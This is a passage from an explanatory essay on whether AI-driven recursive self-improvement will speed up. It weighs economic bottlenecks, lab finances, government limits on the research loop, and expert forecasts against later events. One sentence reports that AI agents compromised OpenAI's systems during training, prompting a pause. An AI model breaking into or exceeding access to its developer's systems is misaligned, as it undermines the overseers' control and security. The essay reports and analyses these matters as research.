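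A small sector can also become important quickly. Suppose AI makes up 0.2% of the economy and triples in size every year while everything else stands still. It adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year, slightly more than the revision from 2.1% to 2.4%. In the third year it adds 3.5 points, and in the fifth it pushes growth past 20%. Weak links would probably stop a real sector from growing this fast for so long, but the example shows why a century-long extrapolation gives little reassurance about the next decade. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether it eventually explodes or fades.

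*Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out in its summary that AI could transform large sectors and raise living standards a great deal while overall growth stagnates, as workers move to the sectors that improve slowly. Looking at particular industries, or at AI research itself, would be a faster test of AI's effects than looking at overall growth.

### AI as a normal technology

A different argument for slow change is based on how people adopt new inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and businesses to adopt them, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A new model may be able to draft a legal argument, but a law firm still needs a product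 it can trust, and then has to change how its lawyers work.

Electric power is the classic case. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. In a more recent case, the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Sam Altman admitted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using reasoning models on a given day.

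Regulation and testing add delays that better AI can't easily remove. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, six of them in clinical trials. If AI made the other four years instant, drugs would arrive less than twice as fast. AI might also design better trials, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients stayed well.

Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement appears to have softened. O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to these patterns. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. But Narayanan still expects that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

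The main problem with using this argument against an intelligence explosion is that research inside an AI company needs very little adoption outside it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes better models from their wider effects, which depend on deployment. A company that invents a better training method can use it without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. AI companies have also adopted AI quickly, as the rise in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents shows.

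In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation data, Narayanan makes a separate argument about the companies themselves, predicting that AI will take over every task people can specify clearly and leave humans the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. Software is the precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code yet ship products only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all rely on similar models will have similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field as a whole slows down.

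Both points are plausible, and the second has some experimental support, since the agents working on weak-to-strong supervision also tended to converge on similar ideas. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is more than the software precedent would suggest. Narayanan's case is therefore much stronger for the economy than for the loop. Very fast AI progress could begin while most businesses are still working out how to use the previous year's models.

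### Paying for the loop

The loop still depends on outside money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which implies that revenue covered slightly less than half of about $21 billion in costs. Revenue had almost tripled in a year, but Fortune reports that it then barely changed for two months.

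If revenue growth stalled for longer, investors might refuse to cover OpenAI's shortfall, and the company would have to spend less on research or new chips. Chip orders and construction projects are especially at risk because a company has to commit to them years before they earn anything. If revenue kept growing, it could pay for more compute and strengthen the feedback loop.

Very fast progress could discourage investment. Aghion and colleagues describe an economic model in which each innovation displaces the one before. If new ones arrive with no time in between, nobody can profit from an innovation before it becomes obsolete, so research that still needs people becomes unprofitable and tapers off. For example, an AI model that costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month recovers its cost in six months. If a rival makes it worthless after three, the company loses half its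 money.

Investors might accept such losses if they expected the eventual winner to earn far more. Some are already investing in self-improving AI. Axios reports that a company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs.

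A short burst of progress on existing chips would also be easier to finance than years of expansion. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after 17 months. If OpenAI's costs and revenue stayed at their third-quarter level for that long, investors would have to provide about $62 billion. A company that could show its research was accelerating could probably raise that much, although it is a huge sum. Finance therefore seems more likely to limit how long the loop keeps growing than to prevent it from starting.

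### Governments and limits on the loop

Governments may not want to wait for growth figures before they act. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make some of the dangers arrive sooner. Nearly every link must improve before the economy speeds up, but breaking just one, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

The United States has already shown that it can restrict AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic returned them to service on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

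Blocking a release mainly affects customers, and a company could keep using the model for research unless the order also forbade that. It might even have more chips for research while it served fewer customers. A block lasting many months would reduce revenue, which could slow the loop, but 19 days is too short to have much effect.

The White House accord of September 2026 is even less strict, consisting of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could discover that research was accelerating dangerously, but none of these steps limits the speed of research.

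Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

Such a wait would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one. If a model takes four months to build and work on the next can't begin until the wait is over, each cycle takes six or seven months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the cycle would take three or four months, so the company would complete only a quarter to a third as many generations a year as it could without the rule. The wait would also set a minimum time between generations, which by Ord's argument rules out growth to infinity by any fixed date.

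The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Lawmakers would have to limit the total improvement over a period, as well as the size of each step.

### Whether competition lets limits hold

A company that waited alone would run a serious risk of falling behind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after Fable's release, so 60 days is a long time to keep the best model out of research. Every company might prefer that all of them wait rather than none, but each would gain most by breaking the limit while its rivals kept to it.

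A law can change that calculation by punishing whoever breaks the limit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support suggests that the leading companies might accept a rule that bound all of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. This worry is reasonable for expensive tests and paperwork, which small companies can least afford, but less convincing for the wait, because the companies with the strongest models would wait most often.

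Companies have also made promises. Narayanan quotes an OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI would presumably decide for itself what counts as safe, possibly with a rival close behind. Companies are more dependable when a failure harms them directly. OpenAI, for example, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after agents compromised its systems.

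Competition between countries is harder to control. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, and an American law would not slow their developers. A few waits of 60 to 90 days could use up much of that lead, which would put pressure on Congress to relax the rule. A treaty could in principle bind both sides if each could check that the other was complying.

Narayanan thinks that a closed research loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used in training. But a closed loop is harder to detect from outside, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show which model is choosing the experiments inside it. Inspectors would need internal records of which models did which work, and time to study them. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, which is about as long as the delay that such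 an inspection would have to enforce.

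## Surveys and forecasts

METR has measured one doubling of pace at one company, which leaves room for disagreement about the next few years. Several groups have surveyed experts and forecasters, and some people and companies have made dated predictions. Some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### The odds of progress three times as fast

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey on the feedback loop. The respondents were 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in general forecasting contests.

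The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training budgets with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

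Tripling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose training compute used to grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute grew about 13.5-fold. Tripling that pace means fitting three such years into one, or growth of about 2,500-fold a year. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate, and training compute still grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 45-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about one and a half times the old pace.

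The median expert gave the tripling a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also asked both groups how likely it would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

The deadline may partly explain why such a large step towards automated research would leave the experts' median almost unchanged. If AI reached that level only at the end of 2027, progress in 2028 would have to be about five times the old pace to make up for normal progress in 2027. The 20.5% is therefore a poor guide to whether progress would eventually triple. Experts thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

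With only 18 participants, replacing a few of them could have changed these medians a lot. Answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and there were signs that some participants had interpreted the tripling differently than METR intended.

### What AI researchers expect

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to predict the pace and effects of AI progress. At about that time, the best model could solve roughly 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark that is now saturated.

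Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which shows how dangerous they thought it would be but not how likely. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute was the most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, and data was raised in five.

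Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected it to require a conceptual breakthrough. Participants suggested that company staff see fast progress firsthand, but also that people who already believe in it are more likely to join, and that their employers want to impress investors. Academics, they said, risk looking like cranks if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. The average answer in any survey of AI researchers therefore depends on how many of each group take part.

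Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview. They invited ten of these through referrals and professional contacts, and seven because of their published work on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions. Such a sample can show what reasons people give for their views, but the share who hold each view may be different in the field as a whole.

Survey wording is another problem. Field and colleagues told participants that in an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". But if each round is faster and brings a larger gain than the last, growth is superexponential, so two participants could accept this definition and still imagine very different futures.

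### A panel with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month, made up of 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the spring 2026 wave, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

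The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 8.5% to the last category, which is the closest to a singularity.

For the AGI question, panelists predicted whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI existed, so they were partly predicting one another's opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the wording and presentation of an earlier question. The institute had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 but had not asked panelists for that probability directly.

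### How earlier forecasts turned out

One of the best checks comes from a survey that asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
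| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They were recruited through social media and a newsletter, and most already expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected this later. Predicting next year's benchmark scores well is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

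Broader groups of forecasters have more often been too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance, but it did win gold by then. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

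Some of these forecasts were less wrong than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A comment on the post notes that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved one.

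Overestimates are common too, especially of how much AI helps people at work. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in late 2025, judged that this had not happened. Todd reports that when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity last spring, Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6 times.

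### A cautious forecaster's misses

Careful forecasts can go out of date quickly, as Greenblatt's did. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered Greenblatt's odds of full automation of AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Later that year, Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May. Greenblatt moved towards earlier dates in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, writing that several models in a row had exceeded expectations.

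Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, that AI progress would speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, also looks too low beside METR's estimate of about 2. The size of the error depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. If its share is about 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about research compute implies, it contributes 2^0.44, or about 1.4 times. If Greenblatt meant only the effect of AI labour, the forecast was slightly below this lower figure. The top of the forecast also matches the bottom of METR's range for the total speed-up, 1.3.

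### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated forecast, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within about three years. The title refers to the year the group considered the single most likely for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than predicted, while its revenue rose slightly faster. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the predicted rate. It also identified some clear misses, such as a prediction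 that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a model in December that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. The following April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

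Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

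The new dates add little to METR's evidence, because METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, much of the reason for moving the dates disappears. Lifland and colleagues support their view with several simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But some of these use Anthropic's figures for automation and self-reported productivity, so they could share the same errors. Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their model had been so wrong, which makes it hard to trust the model after they adjusted it to fit the new data.

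### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a target with no stated probability) | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | A leading model that can train its successor without human help | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |

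Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline. Greenblatt proposes counting it as wrong if AI systems still clearly cannot run AI research with almost no human help by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark based the 60% estimate for 2028 on public evidence, including rising scores on tests of coding and AI engineering. The estimate for 2027 is lower, at 30%, because Clark thinks AI research needs some creativity that AI has not yet clearly shown. If the 30% covers the period to the end of 2027 and nothing has happened by then, Clark's figures imply a 43% chance for 2028 (30 out of the remaining 70).

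Clark writes that if nothing has happened by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. It's good practice to say in advance what a miss would mean, but this conclusion is too strong for a 60% forecast, which should miss four times in ten. If a sceptic says 20%, a success would favour Clark by three to one and a failure would favour the sceptic by two to one, so neither result would settle the argument.

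It could also be hard to tell from outside whether Clark's forecast has come true. The forecast is about what a model can do, and a company might have such a model without letting it work alone or telling anyone. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models with this kind of ability for internal use. Forecasts based on time horizons have a different problem, which is that the abilities relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

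OpenAI will have even more freedom in judging whether it has met its own target of an "automated AI researcher." It had aimed for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and says it now has one, by its own definition. It could define "automated AI researcher" just as flexibly.

Most of these forecasters have a stake in the answer. OpenAI and Clark's company, Anthropic, have a commercial stake. Lifland and colleagues have a different one, since they call for a pause or slowdown in the same post as their new dates. Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable way to forecast technology, but if governments or companies do slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly.

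### Predicting automation and predicting its effects

People who agree on when AI will automate research can still disagree sharply about what happens next. In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters gave similar odds of a threefold acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. But the experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

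Similarly, the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that AI would progress from coding assistant to autonomous developer, but their predictions diverged after that.

Even if Clark and OpenAI are right about automation, their forecasts don't cover whether each later improvement would come sooner than the last. In a future survey, forecasters could assume that a company had fully automated its research and that its supply of chips stayed fixed, then estimate the chance that software would improve faster in the second year than in the first. Those who expect r to be 0.7 should give a low probability and those who expect 1.4 a high one, even if they agree on the date of automation.
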